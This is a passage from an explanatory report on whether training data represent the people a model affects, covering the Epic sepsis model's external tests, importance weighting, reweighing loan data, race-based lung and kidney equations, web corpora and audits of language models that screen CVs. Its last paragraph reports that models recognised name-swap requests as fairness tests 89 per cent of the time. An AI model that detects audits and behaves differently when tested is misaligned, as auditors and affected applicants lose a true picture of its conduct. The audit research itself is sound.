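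More recent reviews find a similar concentration worldwide. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, from March 2026, covers 171 studies of medical AI in clinical use. Among those that reported a location, 95 per cent of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none came from low-income countries. Within China and the United States, the two largest contributors, most patients came from affluent areas. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, from August 2026, reports that about three quarters of public abdominal CT datasets come from the United States, Canada and Europe.

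A hospital elsewhere often cannot find out how much its patients differ from those in the data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84 per cent did not report the ethnic make-up of their data. Even among the American studies, 44 per cent did not report it.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model can fail in a new hospital for reasons other than a difference in patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

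The Michigan team measured the AUC of Epic's sepsis model, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

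In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's model to its labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Training the model on Michigan's own patients with the same kind of labels would not have fixed the fault.

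The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust with its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUC was higher than the old version's at every site. The table gives results for the new version, including the alert threshold each site would need to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

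| Health system | Black patients | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 15% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 5% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 66% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 43% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

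No single alert score suits all four. Their average is about 29, which is right for Oregon, too high for Michigan and too low for the other two. At Michigan, a score of 29 would miss more than 40 per cent of cases.

The researchers found no sign that race itself explained how well the model worked. The model did better where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is more complex and harder to predict. A developer who matched a dataset to Michigan's patients on race and sex, but not on when their sepsis began, would have matched the less important characteristics.

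These results do not show how much the local adjustment helped, because the new version also uses a different type of algorithm and a different approach to the labels, and no site ran it without the adjustment. Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Reweighting one population to resemble another

A developer who has few local records can reweight records from elsewhere. The method, called importance weighting, gives a training record with features *x* the weight

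*w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / *p*_train(*x*)

Here *p*_target(*x*) is how common those features are in the target population, and *p*_train(*x*) is how common they are in the training data.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 records come from city patients and 200 from rural patients, while a hospital's own patients are 40 per cent city and 60 per cent rural. To match the hospital, each city record gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each rural record gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. If a model is wrong for 10 per cent of city patients and 30 per cent of rural patients, its average error is 14 per cent without the weights and 22 per cent with them, and the hospital should expect the second figure. The developer can also multiply each record's loss by its weight during training, so that errors on rural patients count for more.

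Uneven weights make the results less certain. Statisticians often estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 1,000 weighted records are equivalent to about 500 records from the hospital's own patients. If only 10 of the 1,000 were rural, each would have a weight of 60, and the whole dataset would be equivalent to about 28 records.

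*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model can then depend on a few records, or even one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 60 becomes 7.7. This makes the model more stable, but the weighted data no longer match the target population exactly.

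Weighting fails for a group with no records. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with the correct weights, the weighted error equals the error in the target population as long as the training data cover everyone in it. If part of that population is missing, the weighted error is always too low. With no rural records, each city record in the example would have a weight of 0.4, and the calculated error would be 4 per cent instead of 22. Rescaling the weights to average 1 would give 10 per cent, which is the error for city patients alone. The paper's solution still requires collecting a few records of the missing kind from the target population, which are added directly to the training data.

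The usual form of the method, which weights records by their features alone, also assumes that the same features lead to the same outcomes everywhere. Suppose a hospital's patients live far away and arrive later in their illness, so a given temperature and pulse mean a higher risk of sepsis there than elsewhere. If the records do not include travel distance, no weighting by temperature and pulse will correct the prediction. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) reports that such changes in how features relate to outcomes are common in tabular data because relevant variables are missing.

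Weighting by features also doesn't correct wrong labels. If rural clinics failed to record one sepsis case in five, giving their records a weight of 3 would triple the influence of each of those errors on the model.

### Pooled training and local testing

A reasonable compromise is to train on pooled data from many places and test on local records. Pooling supplies enough records from small groups, especially if the developer aims for coverage, which also transferred better between American states. The local test checks whether the model works where people will rely on it. It can also help the developer meet the EU AI Act's duty to consider the setting of use.

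Large hospital groups can go further and retrain the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, which includes nine acute care hospitals, did this with Epic's new model. Epic had first developed the model on data from three other health systems. Mass General Brigham retrained it on about 250,000 of its own patient visits, then ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, but 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions, so the results of even a careful local test depend on which definition is used as the label.

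Small hospitals cannot easily copy this. Two of the nine are critical access hospitals, an American category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months. At that rate, they would need about ten years to reach 250,000.

Testing a model takes fewer records than training one, but the precision of the test depends on the number of sepsis cases, and under one definition the two hospitals had only 31. If a model found about 60 per cent of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 43 and 77 per cent. The group's academic centres had 2,427 cases, which would narrow the range to between 58 and 62 per cent. If a tenth of the 31 cases came from a minority group, the hospitals would have only three cases for judging how well the model worked for those patients.

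Small hospitals could pool their test records with those of similar hospitals. The results from the four health systems suggest that, for sepsis, they should look for hospitals where the illness begins at a similar stage, not only those with a similar ethnic mix.

Testing by group also requires knowing who belongs to each group, which many organisations do not record. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, propose filling this gap with outside data. A bank might know its customers' savings, occupations and loan outcomes, while a census gives occupation and race. One of their methods links the two through occupation, assuming that among people with the same occupation, race has no further connection with savings or loan outcomes. In experiments on three standard datasets, fairness measures calculated from the combined data were close to the real ones.

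However, the researchers split a single dataset to create their two sources, so both described the same population. A bank that uses a census has to assume that its applicants in each occupation have the same racial make-up as residents in that occupation, which is false if discrimination has discouraged some residents from applying. The method also assumes that there are no differences by race within an occupation, but those may be the differences the bank needs to find.

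## When should the data be adjusted towards how society ought to be?

National and local datasets both describe people as they are. If discrimination contributed to their circumstances, a developer can adjust the data towards a normative target, a distribution chosen because it describes how things ought to be. A bank might train a model on records in which two ethnic groups receive loans at the same rate, although one group actually received them twice as often. Whether this makes the bank's decisions fairer depends on why the old rates differed, which usually can't be determined from the records alone.

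### Group sizes, features and labels

A developer can adjust who is in the data, what features each group has, or what label follows from given features. For a group *g*, features *x* and a label *y*, these correspond to the three factors of the data's distribution:

*p*(*g*, *x*, *y*) = *p*(*g*) × *p*(*x* | *g*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *g*)

The first factor is the group's share of the records, the second is how common the features are within the group, and the third is how often group members with those features receive the label. The table shows 1,000 invented loan applicants, with income as the only feature and the loan officers' decision as the label.

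| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 400, of whom 320 approved (80%) | 100, of whom 60 approved (60%) |
| Lower income | 300, of whom 100 approved (33%) | 200, of whom 30 approved (15%) |
| All applicants | 700, of whom 420 approved (60%) | 300, of whom 90 approved (30%) |

Adding more records of the same kind from group B leaves the approval rates at 60 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. Giving group B the same mix of incomes as group A raises its rate to 41 per cent. Changing the labels, so that applicants from B succeed as often as applicants from A with the same income, raises it to 49 per cent. Only the last two changes together close the gap.

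Adjusting the labels implies that the loan officers judged people wrongly or by an unfair standard. Adjusting the incomes, by contrast, makes the data describe people who don't exist, and real borrowers have to repay out of their actual incomes. A developer who believes discrimination caused the income gap may have a moral reason to disregard the gap, but the income records are still correct.

### Two worldviews

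*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces many disagreements about fair algorithms to unstated assumptions about how well data describe people. It distinguishes the construct space, the characteristics a decision-maker would ideally use, from the observed space, the measurements available. For example, a college might want students with potential and determination, but it has only grades, test scores and perhaps a questionnaire to judge them by.

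One worldview, which they call "what you see is what you get", assumes that measurement preserves the differences between people. For any two applicants *p* and *q*,

|true distance between *p* and *q* − measured distance between *p* and *q*| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is small. Two applicants with similar records are then nearly equal in ability, and a college treats them fairly by scoring them similarly. The other worldview, "we're all equal", is about groups. It assumes that ability has almost the same distribution in every group, so that any large difference between groups in the records must come from the way somebody measured them. A college that accepts this can avoid discrimination by making sure that groups receive similar results.

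Each policy does harm if its assumption is false. If a test understates one group's ability and the college trusts the test, able members of that group miss out on places. If the groups really differ and the college equalises their results anyway, Friedler and colleagues point out that members of the better-qualified group receive worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

Lending records can be biased even when two groups really do differ in their ability to repay. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B could repay a loan, but biased officers approved 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. A bank that trusts these records lends too little to group B, while a bank that raises group B's approval rate to 60 per cent lends to some people who cannot repay.

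Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Decisions should then proceed as if the groups did not differ. They treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the difference matters when adjusting training data. If the groups are in fact equal, adjusted data should predict real outcomes better. If they differ and a lender treats them as equal, it should expect more defaults in one group than the adjusted data imply, and someone has to bear that cost.

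The choice also depends on which point in a person's life matters for the decision. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants students who are well prepared on the day of admission and another that wants those with the most potential at birth. A low test score may accurately measure what the first college wants but mislead the second.

Evidence can narrow the choice but rarely decides it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that the true characteristic is typically unmeasurable. Reoffending records, for example, depend on whom the police arrest, and nobody has the real rates to compare them with. A lender could get better evidence by making some loans to applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays.

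### A world without the effects of group membership

*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) describes a normative target in terms of causes. It begins with Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. People are never equal in every respect, so a society has to decide which differences count for a given task. Under anti-discrimination law, for example, two people who differ only in a protected attribute count as equal.

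From this they derive a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. For example, ethnicity affects a loan decision directly if an officer refuses the loan because of the applicant's ethnicity, and indirectly if ethnicity affects schooling, schooling affects income, and income affects the decision.

No one can collect data from this world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by moving people to the equivalent rank in another group. If someone in group B has more debt than 90 per cent of comparable people in that group, the method assigns them the debt found at the same rank among comparable people in group A. It then does the same for every other feature that group membership affects, and finally for the label. People keep their rank within their own group, so the method preserves individual differences.

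One example uses data on criminal defendants from the debate over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. For one non-White man of 63, the method reduced the number of prior offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83 to 30 per cent. Predictions for non-White defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, although they rose for about a quarter of these defendants.

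The method did not adjust the features of White defendants, but some of their predictions still changed because the model trained on the adjusted data gave less weight to prior offences. The prediction for a White woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94 to 53 per cent. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, since a court would need a far more complete account of the causes.

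The approach requires the developer to have a correct diagram of what causes what, including any hidden factor that affects several variables at once. The strict version also treats every effect of a protected attribute as unjust. Bothmann and colleagues defend this as the reading closest to many current laws, but they also define a version in which a society may accept some of the effects. In the loan example, the strict version would raise group B's approval rate to 60 per cent, while someone who accepts the effect of income would raise it only to 49 per cent.

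### Reweighing the loan applicants

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, propose a much simpler adjustment that needs no causal diagram. Their method, reweighing, gives each record a weight so that group and label become statistically independent in the training data:

weight = (group's share × label's share) / (share of records with both)

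In the loan example, group B makes up 30 per cent of applicants, and officers approved 51 per cent of all applicants. If approval had nothing to do with group, 15.3 per cent of the records (30% × 51%) would be approved applications from group B. The actual figure is 9 per cent, so each approved application from group B gets a weight of 15.3/9 = 1.7.

| Group and decision | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
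|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 420 | 0.85 | 357 |
| A, refused | 280 | 1.225 | 343 |
| B, approved | 90 | 1.7 | 153 |
| B, refused | 210 | 0.7 | 147 |

The weighted approval rate is 51 per cent in both group A (357/700) and group B (153/300). The group sizes and the total of 510 approvals stay the same. Kamiran and Calders held the total constant because a bank often has a limited number of loans to give, as a university has a limited number of places. Group B can therefore gain only as many approvals as group A loses.

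They also describe a more intrusive method, relabelling, which changes the recorded decisions. The number of labels to change in each group is

approval gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.3 × (700 × 300) / 1,000 = 63

The developer trains a model to rank the applicants, then changes the 63 highest-ranked refusals in group B to approvals and the 63 lowest-ranked approvals in group A to refusals. This produces the same totals as reweighing, but the developer is also guessing which applicants the officers misjudged. Reweighing avoids that guess by giving every refused applicant in group B the same weight of 0.7, whether or not the refusal was fair.

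Reweighing does not distinguish between features and labels. In the weighted data, 74 per cent of higher-income applicants in group A are approved, compared with 78 per cent in group B. Among lower-income applicants, the rates are 26 and 30 per cent. Applicants from B are now slightly more likely to be approved than applicants from A with the same income, which makes up for B's lower incomes overall. A developer who wanted only equal treatment at equal incomes has gone further than intended.

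### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the old gap came entirely from biased decisions, and 51 per cent of each group could repay, or 357 people in group A and 153 in group B. The officers then approved at least 63 people in A who could not repay and refused at least 63 in B who could. The reweighed totals exactly match the number of people in each group who could repay, and a model that follows them can help creditworthy people in group B without refusing anyone in group A who would have repaid.

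Now suppose the officers judged group A correctly but were too harsh on group B, and 60 per cent of each group could repay. The bank should then approve 600 applicants. Reweighing still aims for 510, so the bank would refuse 27 creditworthy people in group B and 63 in group A. Reweighing therefore corrects a bias that favoured one group at the expense of the other, but when the bias consisted only of wrongful refusals in group B, it leads the bank to refuse creditworthy people in group A as well.

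If the old decisions were accurate, 420 people in group A and 90 in group B could repay. To reach 51 per cent in both groups, even a bank with perfect knowledge would have to refuse 63 people in A who would repay and approve 63 in B who would not. Kamiran and Calders prove that the smallest possible loss of accuracy, with the total number of approvals held constant, is

2 × A's share × B's share × reduction in the gap = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 12.6 percentage points

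The 126 wrong decisions match this figure. They harm the bank and the refused applicants in group A, but also borrowers in group B. Of the 153 borrowers in group B, 63 (41 per cent) would default, and a default can damage a borrower's credit record for years.

Reweighing can also harm a minority that it seems to protect. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on simulated data with correct labels, where a positive label meant an event such as an illness. In one setting, a minority made up a fifth of 10,000 people, and 13.5 per cent of its members had the illness, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Over 3,000 repetitions, reweighing raised the average share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. That is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority.

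The usual checks would not have revealed this, because the difference between the groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. About three quarters of the reduction in the difference came from worse results for the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 points with all six types of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried.

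They explain why a small group is affected most. For a logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, that includes group membership, reweighing a large dataset shifts each group's predictions by

logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The overall rate is closer to the rate of the larger group, which contributes more to it, so the smaller group receives the bigger shift. In the loan example, the shift is −0.37 for group A and +0.89 for group B. This lowers the estimated chance of approval from 55 to 46 per cent for one applicant from A, and raises it from 40 to 62 per cent for one from B.

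Ionescu and colleagues give postpartum depression as a case where the quality of the labels determines whether reweighing helps or harms a minority. If the minority has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers its predicted risk and causes doctors to miss women who need help. If doctors screen these women less often, the records may show fewer cases than there are. Reweighing then raises their predicted risk, which may correct the error. A developer therefore needs to investigate how the labels were produced before choosing weights.

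### The dispute over life insurance

Americans argued about accurate records and fair treatment long before machine learning. Chasalow and Levy retell a conflict from the 1880s that the historian Dan Bouk has studied. Thousands of African Americans were applying for life insurance, and the large companies were mostly willing to sell it to them, but offered Black customers only two thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium that white customers paid. Each dollar of cover therefore cost Black customers 50% more.

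The insurers said the decision was statistical, not racial, and cited the 1870 census and other data showing higher death rates among African Americans. Chasalow and Levy find those rates unsurprising so soon after slavery and with discrimination continuing. But the insurers also claimed that the difference would last forever. Bouk calls this "fatalizing", because the insurers used figures from the past to assign people a fate.

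Starting in 1884, activists and their allies won anti-discrimination laws in a number of Northern states, using two kinds of argument. One, about prediction, was that death rates from the era of slavery could not show how long free people would live, because the Civil War had broken the link between the past and the future. In machine learning terms, they were predicting distribution shift, and new mortality data could in principle have proved them right or wrong.

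The other argument was that equality in insurance was "a matter of right". This argument would have held even if the insurers' figures were accurate and stayed accurate. But if death rates differ and premiums do not, the group that lives longer subsidises the other.

European law has since accepted a similar argument about sex. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 judgment in which the European Court of Justice barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums from 21 December 2012. The court did not need to reject the clear evidence that male drivers have more accidents.

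### Race in lung and kidney tests

Medicine has recently tried changing a reference population on a large scale. To judge a lung test, a doctor compares how much air a patient can blow out with what is expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 also used race, and predicted lower values for Black people than for White people, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient.

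Defenders could say that these equations accurately described healthy people in each group. Critics replied that poverty, pollution and poor health care may have reduced the lung function of the Black volunteers whose results set the standard. If so, the equations treated the effects of disadvantage as normal. In 2022 the initiative produced race-neutral equations from the same kind of data, using weights that prevent the largest group from dominating the average.

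James Diao and colleagues estimated the consequences in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), using data on 369,077 people. In the United States, the new equations could change the diagnosis of impaired breathing for 12.5 million people. One category of impairment would become 141 per cent more common among Black people and 69 per cent less common among White people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

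The old and new equations predicted symptoms, use of health care and death about equally well, so predictive accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. The choice depends more on the consequences of a diagnosis, which can bring treatment or compensation but can also disqualify someone from a physically demanding job or make a surgeon reluctant to operate. The new equations could change work eligibility for 2.28 million people. A race-neutral average may also miss early disease in White patients whose results have fallen but still exceed the common standard.

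The kidney equations involved a similar correction. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, adults waiting for a kidney usually begin to accumulate waiting time when the estimate falls to 20. The multiplier raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, which was too high to qualify.

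In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues published an equation that estimates kidney function without using race, and compared its estimates with direct measurements. The old equation had overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 units in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 units in others. The errors for the two groups became similar in size, though opposite in direction, because the error increased for patients who were not Black.

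More Black patients now count as having kidney disease, which can give them earlier access to specialists and transplants. Some critics object that lower estimates of kidney function can also stop Black people from donating a kidney or lead doctors to withhold drugs, while higher estimates may delay diagnosis in everyone else. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, partly addresses both complaints. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both markers, but not race, were more accurate and left smaller differences between the groups.

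The American transplant system also corrected its old records, requiring hospitals from January 2023 to find Black patients whom the multiplier had delayed and restore their waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing. The hospitals could recalculate each result because they knew the formula that had caused the error, but a bank can seldom work out what an unbiased loan officer would have decided.

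### Who sets the target?

Requiring groups to be equal does not determine the level at which they should be equal. In the loan example, reweighing brings both groups to 51 per cent, while moving group B to the equivalent ranks in group A brings both to 60 per cent. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) note in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that the ranks can also be moved the other way, which here would bring both groups to 30 per cent. All three methods remove the effect of group membership, but the bank would make 510, 600 or 300 loans respectively.

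Developers also have to decide which groups to equalise. In an experiment on mortgages, Leininger and colleagues removed the effects of race but not gender, although they acknowledge that gender could also count as a protected attribute. A target can be wrong for the task, as when Google's Gemini image generator added racial diversity to pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi era.

Engineers who leave the data alone, as a critic may recommend, still adopt a target, which is the pattern of past decisions. St George's did this when it copied its selection panel. Bothmann and colleagues respond to the critic by arguing that people outside machine learning should decide which attributes to protect, what makes two people equal for the task, and how their treatment should depend on it. Developers should then estimate the quantities those decisions require. This division of work exposes the value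 judgements to criticism but does not prevent bad ones, and Bothmann and colleagues concede that no technique can repair a discriminatory answer to these questions.

### Accuracy and calibration

Adjusting the data may make a model's scores misleading. If the loan officers' decisions were accurate, a model fitted to the reweighed data will give applicants in group B an average score of 51 per cent when only 30 per cent can repay. A bank that used these uncalibrated scores to decide how much to set aside for bad loans would set aside too little.

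However, calibration against the old labels is not a strength if those labels were biased. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) groups equal calibration with the measures that suit the "what you see is what you get" view, because it allows recorded outcomes to differ between groups. A score can match biased approvals perfectly and still understate how many people in group B would repay.

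Leininger and colleagues similarly argue that the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from testing models against biased outcomes. They simulated credit applications in a biased world and in a fair one, then trained models under an increasingly strict requirement to give both groups the same average prediction. The stricter models did worse when tested on the biased world but better on the fair one.

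In the fair world, the groups also had the same rate of positive outcomes. This makes it possible for a model to have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equally reliable positive predictions in both groups. When the rates differ, it is mathematically impossible for a model with imperfect predictions to have all three.

Leininger and colleagues applied two causal adjustment methods to 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9 per cent of White applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants. Adjusting the data reduced the gap in the model's approval rates from about 19 percentage points to about 1. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713.

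The mortgage experiment is weaker evidence than the simulation, where the researchers knew the fair world's outcomes because they had built it. They tested each mortgage model on data adjusted in the same way as its training data, so the result shows that a model can predict the adjusted approvals, but not that a fair Wisconsin would have produced them. The label was also the lender's decision, so the data do not show which applicants could repay.

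A bank with reliable repayment records can avoid part of the problem by separating prediction from policy. It can estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from unadjusted data, then decide openly how much extra risk to accept for the sake of fairness. This keeps the estimates calibrated and the cost of the policy visible. Ionescu and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, where a hospital could set a separate threshold for each group so that the model misses the same share of cases in every group.

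### Legal limits on using protected attributes

Separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it makes a decision, and the law may forbid that. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, based on race or sex. Kamiran and Calders add that it seems contradictory to use a protected attribute in a decision to make the decision independent of it. They therefore use the attribute only while training the model.

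Deleting the attribute alone may not satisfy the law either. Kamiran and Calders point to Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic that generally belongs to people of their sex. A developer may therefore have to prevent a model from using proxy features while having only limited freedom to use the attribute itself.

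Reweighing may achieve little under these restrictions. Suppose the bank's model can use only income. From the original records it learns approval rates of 76 per cent for higher incomes and 26 per cent for lower ones. From the reweighed records it learns 75 and 27 per cent. If the bank lends to everyone whose predicted approval rate is above 50 per cent, it makes the same decisions with either set of records, approving 57 per cent of group A and 33 per cent of group B. Balancing the training data leaves this gap unchanged because income still differs between the groups.

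The weights can have a larger effect when the model has more features, though this is partly because the model can use proxies to identify members of group B. Ionescu and colleagues included group membership in their models and caution that the results may differ where developers leave it out.

Correcting the label avoids much of this conflict. Obermeyer's team did this without using race when they replaced cost of care with chronic illness as the label. A bank could train on repayment instead of its officers' decisions, if it also lent to some applicants it would normally refuse. It would need to know applicants' groups to check the result, but not to decide who gets a loan.

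## What can "representative" mean for general-purpose models trained on web data?

A bank that trains a model on its own loan records can count the applicants in them and choose the labels. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank CVs cannot do either, because the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model that its developer trained on broad data, mostly from the web, before anyone knew which jobs or applicants it would be used to assess.

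### Web pages as a sample of people

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and gains another 3 to 5 billion a month. It leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media.

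The web pages used to train general-purpose models are not a sample of any defined population. A person can appear once for every page they have written, so people who only read the web do not appear. As with hospital files, nobody knows any person's chance of inclusion, so survey weights cannot be calculated. The possible reference populations include people who write for the web, everyone alive, the model's users and the people those users will make decisions about.

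*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) estimates that English makes up about 45 per cent of the text in Common Crawl and Chinese about 5 per cent. About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China, so Chinese is under-represented by a factor of more than three relative to the world's population. This gap matters far more to a hospital in Chengdu than to one in Leeds.

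Languages other than English are also unevenly represented. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, lists the languages in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text. German accounts for 9.4 per cent of the documents and Indonesian for 2.0 per cent, although Indonesia has more than three times as many people as Germany. Developers also affect each language's share when they select documents for training. The Apertus team kept only the highest-quality tenth or third of the documents in each of 20 languages with plentiful data, and sampled documents in the other languages at random.

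A long list of languages can give a false impression of coverage. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that its dataset includes 1,868 combinations of language and script, but that in 70 per cent of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. If a model's training text in a language is largely scripture, it contains little about chest pain or job applications.

Filtering changes the mix again. The makers of C4, a widely used extract of Common Crawl, removed pages using blocked websites and lists of offensive words. The remaining English text leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Filtering by word removes a support group's page along with an insult if both contain the same listed word. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that C4's word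 list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

### The people who rate the answers

After this first stage, developers tune the model using people's judgements of which answers are better. These judgements can come from a small group of people. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors, mainly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia. It acknowledged that they did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

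A year later, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to several language models. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and better-off Americans than models trained only on web data did. These were early models, but tuning still comes last, so a small group's preferences can override patterns learned from billions of pages. Some developers now have another model rate the answers by a set of written principles, which gives the people who write the principles much of the influence that human raters had.

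### Tests of models that screen CVs

Outsiders can rarely examine the training data, so they mostly test a model's decisions. They borrow the method of field experiments on employers, in which researchers send out applications that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, usually the name. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

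Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a telephone interview. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The table shows five of the models.

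| Model | Released | White rate minus Black rate | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points | No |

The oldest model favoured White names about as strongly as the human employers had. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

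Gaps of this size are small for any one applicant but add up across many. With a gap of 2.12 percentage points, a tool that screened 10,000 applicants with Black names would reject about 212 more of them than if the same people had White names.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' tuning first overcorrected the preferences models had learned from web text and later came closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and because they included only one model from 2023, they cannot tell whether the difference is between generations or specific to GPT-3.5-turbo. If they are right, the composition of the web data is a poor guide to how a finished model will treat applicants.

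A second audit found even less. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Again, only the names differed. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

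A finding of no gap means little unless the test could have detected one. The researchers checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their method recovered a large disparity almost exactly (0.48 of an injected 0.50) but could not reliably detect the smallest. They also found that obvious tests are uninformative. When a model ranked the same application under four names, the result was a tie every time, and when asked afterwards, the models described such requests as tests of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The useful evidence came from rankings that mixed applications of different quality, so that no single request looked like a test.

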